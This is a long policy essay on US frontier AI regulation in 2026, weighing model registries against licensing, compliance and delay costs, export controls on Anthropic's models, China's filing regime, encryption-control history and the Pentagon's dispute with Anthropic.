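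Supporters on the left see some value in the friction. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* argues that approval before sale makes companies find harms before the public does. But Ball thinks developers can refine safeguards only by watching large numbers of people use their models. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by Encode, adds that many of the worst risks come from models used inside the companies. Barriers to release would lengthen the time before outsiders can examine those models.

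Toner's objection applies to approval at the point of release, and requiring developers to give notice when training starts would partly address it. The argument about delay does not apply to a simple registry, because developers can keep working once they have filed an entry.

### Fixed costs and the firms below the line

Lyons argues that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups. If preparing a model for review costs $2 million in lawyers, staff and tests, that adds 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but 10 per cent to the cost of a $20 million one. Lyons does not doubt Sam Altman's sincerity in asking the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, but notes that established firms in other industries have often welcomed regulation because it spares them competition. Licensing may also push companies towards similar products, because each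 must meet the same requirements.

The obvious reply is to exempt small developers. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would not cover the $20 million model, because its thresholds are $500 million in yearly revenue and $100 million in training compute. LawAI told a California policy group that the worry about innovation is weaker for rules that affect a few well-funded developers than for rules that affect many start-ups.

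A revenue-based exemption can discourage growth in companies just below the threshold. A company earning $490 million from its model might turn down a $20 million contract if the profit would not cover the cost of the resulting duties. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties or giving growing companies a year or two to comply. A revenue test can also miss a richly funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before it sells anything. A compute test would cover that laboratory but might also cover a small one that has raised enough money for a single large training run.

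Rules that apply only to large firms can also hurt small ones, because many small firms build their products on open-weight models that bigger companies trained. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of July 24 with 25 signatories, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Several signatories have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta has released such models.

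The signatories concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. A licence would be especially hard to design for open weights. If it required developers to monitor users or close accounts, no developer of an open model could comply, so a seemingly moderate condition would amount to a ban. Registration does not raise this problem, since a developer can describe an open model as easily as a closed one.

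### A framework that the largest firms saw

Opponents of licensing have long predicted that large companies would help to write the rules, and the August framework gave them an example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House meeting on it, while Semafor reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Companies that have read the framework can plan their testing and launch dates around it, which gives them an advantage over those that have to guess its contents.

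On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups told Trump that this secrecy could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the largest laboratories' models, though they accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the text. The signatories included the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen and Fight for the Future. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, but it was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

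It is less clear whether the framework's exclusion of open models hurts their developers. Nolan reports that some people expect the exclusion to help these companies catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Banks, hospitals and other cautious buyers would be most likely to do so, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

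Critics on the left are more worried about an alliance between the government and the leading companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the June order does not define a "trusted partner" or limit how long early access lasts, so officials and developers could keep a model within a favoured circle indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman, which the article cites, advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. In an example from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

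The two disagree about the remedy. Just Security fears that a compulsory process would lock in the leading firms' advantage. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, comes close to this position, calling the informal system worse in some ways than an "FDA for AI". An agency acting under a statute would have to give reasons and hear appeals. Published rules would remove the advantage that firms gain from seeing a secret framework, though large firms would still find compliance cheaper.

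### Trade secrets

A government registry of frontier models would put competing companies' plans in one place, where a single thief or careless official could expose them all. Testing increases the risk, since testers may need the model itself. Ball and Frazier warned that if agencies handled the information badly, developers would conclude that "cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership". They wanted CISA to handle the information as carefully as the unpatched software flaws that security researchers already report in confidence.

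Officials reportedly plan to keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Trump's order also promises confidentiality, but it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a contract. A statute could give developers a right to compensation, and a registry could further reduce the risk of leaks by holding only descriptions of models, as Hadfield and colleagues proposed.

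### Definitions that age

Ball doubts that "the model" will remain a workable unit of regulation. Laboratories already produce many versions, and he expects some future systems to keep learning after release, with weights that change daily or differ between users. Under the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed, a model that never stopped training would pass the 20 per cent mark for a new entry without there being a distinct new version to register.

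Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. An essay in Lawfare adds that laws without an expiry date tend to outlive their purpose, and gives California's SB 53 as an example of a state experiment that may become permanent. Congress can let an agency update the threshold or make the law expire, as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would after seven years. Ball would instead regulate laboratories, because they change less than their models do. This would also cover models used internally, but someone would still have to decide which laboratories to regulate.

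The James Madison Institute objects to treating AI as one industry, which it compares to putting power generation and electric toasters under the same rules. This is a good argument against a single regulator for every use of AI. It is a weaker argument against rules for frontier models, because governments do regulate power stations separately from toasters.

### Free speech

If the constitutional objection succeeds, Congress cannot require licenses for models, however cheap and quick the process. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases the objection on two First Amendment rights. The first is Americans' right to receive information regardless of its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The second is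 developers' right to editorial control, which Barthold says they exercise when they choose training data and set guardrails, much as a newspaper editor chooses articles.

Requiring a licence to publish is a "prior restraint", meaning that people need permission before they speak. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. Castro notes that even the narrow rule requiring former national security officials to submit their books for review has caused years of disputes. Barthold cites *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), in which the Supreme Court sided with a union organiser whom Texas had arrested for addressing workers without the required card. Texas defended the card as a form of registration, so the case may help opponents of registration as well as licensing.

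It is uncertain whether these cases extend to frontier models. Barthold's main targets are restrictions on content, such as bans on AI companions for minors or on expert advice from chatbots. A reviewer who asks whether a model can write a working cyberattack is assessing what the software can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. Courts faced a similar question about encryption software in the 1990s. Judges also disagree about whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants argued that they were, but a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the lawsuit, which concerned a teenager's suicide. Barthold thinks the ruling is plainly wrong, but the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

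A narrower objection to reporting duties is that the government may not force a company to speak. Lawfare reports that Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Coleman (2026), in slides for the free-speech group FIRE, notes that courts often reject compulsory disclosures that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome. By that standard, a duty to report who owns a model and how much compute trained it looks fairly safe, but a duty to predict what harm users might do with the model's words is more open to challenge.

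The Cato Institute fears that even voluntary standards may lead cautious developers to suppress lawful speech once auditors and government buyers expect compliance. It suggests limiting any standards to a short list of catastrophic harms and keeping them content-neutral. Amodei's four risks are close to such a list.

### From a list to control

Loesel objects that a government standing between a company and its revenue can always ask for something more. One administration might ask for proof that a model will not help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where he says an algorithm registry turned into a licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in TIME's 2023 article *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* that only "Orwellian" surveillance could stop people from training frontier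 models without permission. Few computing clusters are now large enough to need watching, but more would be if regulators kept lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

In *Leviathan Waking* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Ball used a parable to make his case about voluntary schemes. He imagined a country with a large drug industry and no FDA, where officials boast that drugs need no licence. Then a company warns that its new cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose. Anthropic had given officials a similar warning about Mythos, and within months officials were deciding which customers could use Anthropic's models.

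In May, Castro wrote that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could easily hold up the company's products. The Commerce Department did hold them up a month later, without a registry or a licensing law. Londoño concludes that the executive branch can punish a developer as long as it has some legal tool, and he wants Congress to define when officials may intervene and to subject them to oversight. Loesel would answer that even if one administration creates a power with good intentions, the next one inherits it.

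## What reporting rules and export controls have cost developers

A developer subject to these rules may have to pay people to write reports, hold back a finished model while officials examine it, or give up foreign customers. These costs differ widely, though critics often treat them as a single burden on innovation. Writing reports costs a frontier developer very little. Delays and lost customers can cost far more, but the evidence on both is weaker than either critics or supporters of the rules suggest.

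### The price of filing a report

BIS estimated that the quarterly reports it proposed in September 2024 would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, shared among at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's full-time work.

Three trade associations told BIS that this estimate was too low. CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), reported that its members found such reporting took considerably longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and gave the best explanation. It said a single report would need information from lawyers and from the people who run the computing clusters, train the models, test them for dangerous abilities and forecast customers' demand.

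The Chamber also misread the figure, calling 333 hours the maximum for each company. That number is the lowest average the estimate allows, because the average rises if fewer than 15 companies share the 5,000 hours. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

None of the associations offered its own figure, although SIIA's letter comments on individual questions in the compulsory survey that BIS had sent out that January, so some of its members had presumably seen the survey and knew how long it took to answer. None asked BIS to drop the reporting duty. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and for a short confirmation when nothing had changed. BIS could have agreed to all of these requests and still learned most of what it wanted to know.

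SIIA also worried about start-ups. The Federal Register notice had already addressed that concern, stating that every company above the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours that the BIS rule would take in its first year. He concluded that official estimates are probably too low in general. His results for this rule give that conclusion little support, since ChatGPT's estimate was below BIS's, Grok's was slightly above it and Claude's was more than three times BIS's figure. A chatbot's guess is also weak evidence of how long the work takes, because it isn't based on observing anyone do it. Rinehart partly concedes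 this when he calls all the estimates "heroic".

The hours can still serve as a range. The table prices them at two of the hourly rates in Rinehart's article ($100.61 for a staff lawyer and $395 for a contract software engineer). It then compares the higher cost with $100 million of computing.

| Estimate for the BIS rule | Hours per company | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $395 an hour | Higher cost as a share of $100 million |
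|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $28,200 | $110,600 | 0.11% |
| BIS, with 15 companies | 333 | $33,500 | $131,500 | 0.13% |
| Grok | 380 | $38,200 | $150,100 | 0.15% |
| Claude | 1,140 | $114,700 | $450,300 | 0.45% |

The $100 million is a cautious benchmark because legislators have used it as the threshold for regulating a developer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, as it stood that October, covered only developers that had spent at least that much on compute. The AI Kill Switch Act applies the same threshold to a single model.

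The highest dollar estimate, quoted by Rinehart, is between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. It comes from Peko Wan, who heads a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency and does not train frontier models. Even her upper figure is 0.8 per cent of $100 million. Filing would cost 5 per cent of that sum if a company spent about 12,700 hours a year on it at the engineer's rate, which is 38 times the hours BIS expected.

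These sums leave out some costs. BIS's estimate does not include the cost of testing, because its rule asked only for the results of tests that developers had already run. Laws that require developers to evaluate their models, such as the EU's, will cost more to obey. The work may also fall to a few specialists in the weeks before a launch, when their time is worth much more than their wages. The sums also omit the risk to secrecy, which concerned all three associations and can't be measured in hours of work. SIIA objected to BIS's plan to collect answers by email because an intruder in one inbox could find both an encrypted file and the separate message with its password.

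Cost estimates for other rules are easy to misapply to frontier developers. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system, such as software for sorting job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures don't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which were added to the Act later. The California estimates in Rinehart's article, which run to billions of dollars, are for privacy rules that affect as many as 52,326 businesses, not for SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. They add up a small cost per business across all those businesses, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a duty that falls on a dozen.

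Official estimates of paperwork burdens are unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. But filing would have to cost at least ten times the estimate to noticeably slow a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

### What a month of waiting is worth

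Waiting is a different matter, because frontier models improve so quickly. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures this with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and finds the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 109.5 days. The growth during a delay is therefore

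2^(days of delay ÷ 109.5) − 1

For the delays that have come up in this dispute, that gives:

- 12 per cent for the 18 days of export controls on Fable 5
- 21 per cent for the 30 days allowed in Trump's June order
- 33 per cent for the 45 days in Senator Warner's bill
- 77 per cent for the 90 days in the May draft of the order.

Suppose the best models can do a 24-hour task on the day a developer gives one of them to the government. If the trend continues, the newest models would be able to do 29-hour tasks 30 days later, when the public gets that model, and 42-hour tasks after 90 days.

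These percentages measure how out of date a model is by the time people can use it, not how much progress the country loses. The developer's researchers keep working while officials run their tests. If a laboratory releases four models a year and each waits 30 days, the public is always 30 days behind where it would have been, but the rate of progress stays the same. The delays would add up only if each review also held up work on the next model, in which case the laboratory would lose 120 days a year, about a third of its time.

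Real reviews probably fall between these cases, since the August framework reportedly limits but does not block employees' access to a model under review.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although for some tasks it rests on very few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A change of that size would put the growth during a 30-day delay between 19 and 23 per cent. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

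Handling tasks that are 21 per cent longer may not take 21 per cent more ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour. Progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though each is a tenfold increase. Outside the range from two minutes to half an hour, METR's assumption was roughly right. The best models now handle tasks that take people many hours, so this problem distorts today's percentages less than it would have a few years ago.

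The tasks may not resemble real work, which is a more serious concern. Most of METR's older tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models learn that kind of task best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

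Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied.

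How far a model falls behind during a delay depends on how fast ability grows, not on its level. Even if models can do only a thirty-third of what the benchmarks suggest, a delayed model becomes outdated just as quickly if ability doubles at the same rate. If ability at real work doubles every six months instead, it grows 12 per cent during a 30-day wait and 41 per cent during a 90-day wait. A month's delay is therefore noticeable on any of these assumptions, and the 90 days in the May draft would have been a serious setback.

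### Eighteen days without Fable

The June shutdown is the only case in which a government order took a frontier model away from people already using it. Fable lost 18 days, which is 4 to 6 per cent of the 10 to 15 months that many models stay in use. It lost them in its first weeks, when it had the fewest rivals.

Legion LegalTech, the San Jose company that sued, has given the fullest account of harm to a customer. It builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company cannot win back competitive ground lost during a suspension. The coverage gives no dollar amount for the damage.

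The claim looks overstated. Fable had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and the company's older models, which Legion could have relied on until June 9, stayed available throughout. Legion's competitors lost Fable the same evening, so Legion would have fallen behind only those getting better results from another developer's model. A shutdown a year after launch, when thousands of firms had rebuilt their products around the model, would have done much more damage, and nothing in the Commerce Department's legal theory would have prevented one.

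The measure, which Commerce justified on security grounds, also interrupted an allied government's safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing how secure both models were and lost access to them.

Fear of another order may cost more than the 18 days did. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) described European and Canadian leaders' concern that arbitrary American rules could cut off projects in their countries. HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their contracts and prepare for the sudden loss of an American model. A customer that follows this advice pays for a second supplier, possibly a foreign one, even if Commerce never issues another order. The firm also noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey a similar order without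 shutting everyone out. Building and running such checks for a worldwide service would cost far more than a quarterly report.

### Releases since the shutdown

By the end of the year, there was little sign that the events of June had frightened developers into holding models back. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public nine days after Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 ready by early October. By the third week of November, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google had published data on Gemini 4 Argon. METR's new doubling time, estimated from public models, is 3.6 months, if anything slightly shorter than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart.

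This makes a large slowdown unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. METR's trend covers a much longer period than the months since June, and a release date does not show how long a finished model waited. Developers were also using AI to speed up their own work during these months, which could hide the effect of a few weeks' review. Separating the two effects would require the dates on which each developer thought a model was ready, which the public cannot see because the August framework is unpublished.

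### What happened to satellites and chips

Export controls that last for years give foreign competitors time to take a developer's customers, which an 18-day order does not. Training a model costs the same however many countries it is sold in. If half of a developer's revenue comes from abroad, losing those customers halves the money available to pay for the next model. American satellite makers and chip companies have both faced long-lasting controls.

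In October 1998, amid investigations into American companies' help with Chinese rocket launches, Congress passed a law moving commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons. The change took effect in March 1999, and most commercial satellites did not return to Commerce's rules until 2014. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for their return, said in 2012 that the American share of commercial satellite exports had fallen from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005.

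That comparison is weaker because it starts four years before the rule changed. The market also collapsed in the early 2000s, when telecommunications companies ran out of money and ordered fewer satellites, and European manufacturers had grown stronger with their governments' support. Still, American manufacturers clearly lost some orders because of the controls. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without American parts, which it could sell for launch on Chinese rockets without US government approval.

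A 2007 survey of the space industry by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory is more useful here because it covered compliance costs and lost sales separately. Companies reported spending about $50 million a year on complying with the export rules from 2003 to 2006 and losing about $600 million a year in foreign sales. The companies themselves judged why they had lost customers, and they had reason to blame a rule they disliked. But even if they overstated their lost sales threefold, the losses would still have been about four times the cost of compliance.

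Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. After the controls were announced, the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the wider market, a total loss of $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost Chinese customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

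This is better evidence than a survey because it does not depend on what companies say about themselves. However, it covers export restrictions on Chinese customers in general, so it does not isolate the effect of the chip rules that began in October 2022. A fall in share prices also reflects what investors feared that day, which may include Chinese retaliation or a wider trade war as well as the loss of sales banned by the rule.

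Nvidia's case shows how hard it is to infer lost innovation from lost sales. In April 2025 the government told the company it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter, mostly on stock it could no longer sell, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders. Its revenue that quarter was still $44.1 billion, 69 per cent more than a year earlier. Its annual research and development spending had risen from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion over the two financial years after the first chip controls.

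Demand for AI chips outside China was growing so fast that Nvidia was limited more by how many it could get made than by how many it could sell. Critics of the controls can answer that the company would have spent even more with its Chinese revenue intact, and they may be right. But Chinese officials were also urging companies there to buy domestic chips, so Nvidia might have lost part of that market without any American rule. An AI developer with plenty of other customers might get through a similar loss just as easily, while one that was short of money might not.

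None of these figures can be converted into weeks of delay for an AI model. The satellite survey counted sales, the New York Fed researchers measured the value and health of companies, and Nvidia's accounts show what it spent on research but not what it would otherwise have discovered. Anthropic's accounts may eventually help, since it must report its revenue now that it has sold shares to the public. They will cover the weeks when Fable was offline, but Fable had been on sale for only three days before then, so there will be very little earlier revenue for comparison.

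## Whether a duty to register becomes a power to forbid

Filing a report is a small burden for a frontier developer, so many opponents of a registry worry more about what it could become. Loesel points to China, where he says officials began with a light register of algorithms and ended with a veto over which chatbots the public may use. American encryption controls moved in the opposite direction, from requiring licences to requiring only a notice. In 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models without any registration law.

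### China's filing system

In March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began requiring companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app's users see. The duty applied to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A company had ten working days after launch to report its name, the type of algorithm and its own assessment of the risks, so filing could not delay the launch.

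Article 17 of the 2023 rules for generative AI required providers of similar services to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 rules. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise compares the two texts and finds that they require essentially the same thing. Lawyers who had guided companies through the process said it worked very differently in practice.

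A company with a public chatbot first completes the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and then a second procedure that lawyers call large-model filing. For the second, the company submits its security assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and gives officials accounts to test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. The lawyers agreed that officials look mainly at content, which under the 2023 rules must reflect "core socialist values".

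Scholars have disagreed about whether China's system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Zhang reported that many firms merely register their assessments instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators made registration work like licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence since then favours Sheehan, and for public chatbots the duty to file did become a licensing requirement. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reviews the official documents and classes the Chinese system as "pre-market approval", because a company that does not meet the requirements may be unable to launch.

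Loesel's account of how this happened is too simple, though. The original register still exists and is mostly a formality. When generative AI arrived, officials built a stricter procedure beside it. They also had other tools, and in the summer of 2023 they were using a 2018 security assessment for new technologies that also involved the police. China could probably have required approval for chatbots even without a register of recommendation algorithms.

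Other registration requirements have not become powers to forbid. Pi and colleagues compare China's register with Britain's, which requires central government bodies to describe the algorithms they use. The British register requires no approval before a system goes into use and carries no penalty for failing to update an entry. The comparison is limited, since a government has less reason to block its own software than a private company's chatbot.

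The Chinese case shows how officials can turn a filing into a permission by delaying their acceptance of it. The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed has a similar weakness, although they rule out licensing. Because businesses could use only registered models, an official who delayed an entry could keep a model off much of the market. Congress could prevent this by making a registration valid as soon as the developer files it.

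### How many services have passed, and at what cost

The CAC counted 190 filed generative AI services in August 2024. The total reached 302 by the end of that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 439 by the end of June 2025, according to MLex (2025). By then, local offices had also recorded 233 applications that run on already filed models and so follow a simpler procedure. A pass rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and companies that fail can keep trying.

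They also do not show how long approval takes. A consultancy's guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), estimates that a full filing takes three to six months, which is weak evidence but the only estimate available. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) notes that Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and had opened it to the whole public by September, after a filing and government approval. The filing cannot explain all of that wait of more than five months, since the final rules took effect only in August.

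If the consultancy is right, a Chinese company waits three to six times the 30 days in Trump's June order. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task the newest models can handle would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 during that wait.

Even so, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier. The Center for American Progress counts DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models, and Anthropic says Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable. DeepSeek's service completed the filing, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Approval before launch has not stopped these companies from building strong models.

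An American licence would hinder developers far more than the Chinese procedure does if it stopped them from training a model or from releasing it anywhere. The Chinese procedure mainly concerns services for the public in China, so a laboratory can carry on with its research, sell to businesses or launch abroad while it waits. Some Chinese cities also pay companies to comply, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese laboratories would have moved without the filing, or separate its effect from that of American chip controls.

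### How encryption went from a licence to a notice

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials readily approved mass-market programs only if the secret keys were short, usually 40 bits, so software companies sold a weaker version abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of computers to find one such key in three and a half hours.

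Another Berkeley student, Daniel Bernstein, had asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in California, held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules at the end of 1996, and Patel ruled against those rules too.

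A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had no clear standards for refusing a licence and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The full court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, Commerce changed the rules to let anyone post encryption source code on the internet if they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped that notice requirement for most published code that uses standard methods.

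Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government but did not by itself force it to relax the export controls. No appeals court ruling against the controls was in force when Commerce relaxed them, and another federal judge had sided with the government in a similar case in 1996. The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case.

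By then, commerce and technology had undermined the controls. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were selling it. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. More than half the House had co-sponsored a bill to end most of the restrictions. Officials relented once the controls were hurting American sellers, foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere, and the government might well lose in court.

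This history is evidence that government control over a technology can shrink as well as grow. But it offers AI developers little reassurance, because almost eight years passed between Bernstein's first request and the new rules, far longer than a frontier model stays in use. His argument also suits open-weight models better than closed ones, because he wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic wanted to sell access to a model whose weights it keeps secret.

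### Voluntary review under threat

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has made the fullest case that the United States already licenses frontier models. He concedes that none of the administration's steps since April created a licensing system by itself, but argues that together they let the president set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the model can be released to the public.

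The export controls on Anthropic matter to his argument because of their effect on other developers. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later, Altman announced it as "Bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the same pressure on developers, who can formally wait out the 30-day review and release a model over officials' objections but know they may then face legal and financial reprisals. Within a week of the letter to Anthropic, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) wrote that Commerce Secretary Lutnick was "effectively creating a licensing regime".

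The administration denies this, as it did in July when it said that OpenAI had needed no permission for GPT-5.6. That was largely correct as a matter of law, since OpenAI had received no order. But the statement is hard to reconcile with Kessler's warning the same month about the tools available to BIS.

American courts have found coercion in requests described as voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of books it thought unfit for young people. It had no power to ban anything, but its letters mentioned prosecution and the police followed up on them. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. A developer could use the case only if a court accepted that releasing a model is a form of speech, which remains unsettled. Still, the Court's reasoning fits Conner's point that a request can work as an order when the person making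 it can punish a refusal.

The evidence for Conner's argument is strong for June and July, when Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners and OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. It is weaker for models released since August, because the framework is secret and no developer has publicly tested the consequences of refusing. In October, Conner himself still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

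He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. But he fears that a president who can hold up a release in secret will use that power against enemies, or demand changes to what a model says.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main reason people take the fear of retaliation seriously. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on February 24 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models because they were essential to national security. The two threats are hard to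 reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Anthropic refused. In a post on February 27, Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon completed the formal designation in early March under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

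In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The whole justification rested on a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote it emailed Anthropic to say that they were "very close" to a new contract.

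The government's reasons had also shifted. In March the Pentagon told Lin's court that Anthropic might switch off its model during a military operation. A week later it dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with an update. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running on national security systems. Yet in May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still warning that the company might switch off its model, even as officials looked for ways to use Mythos.

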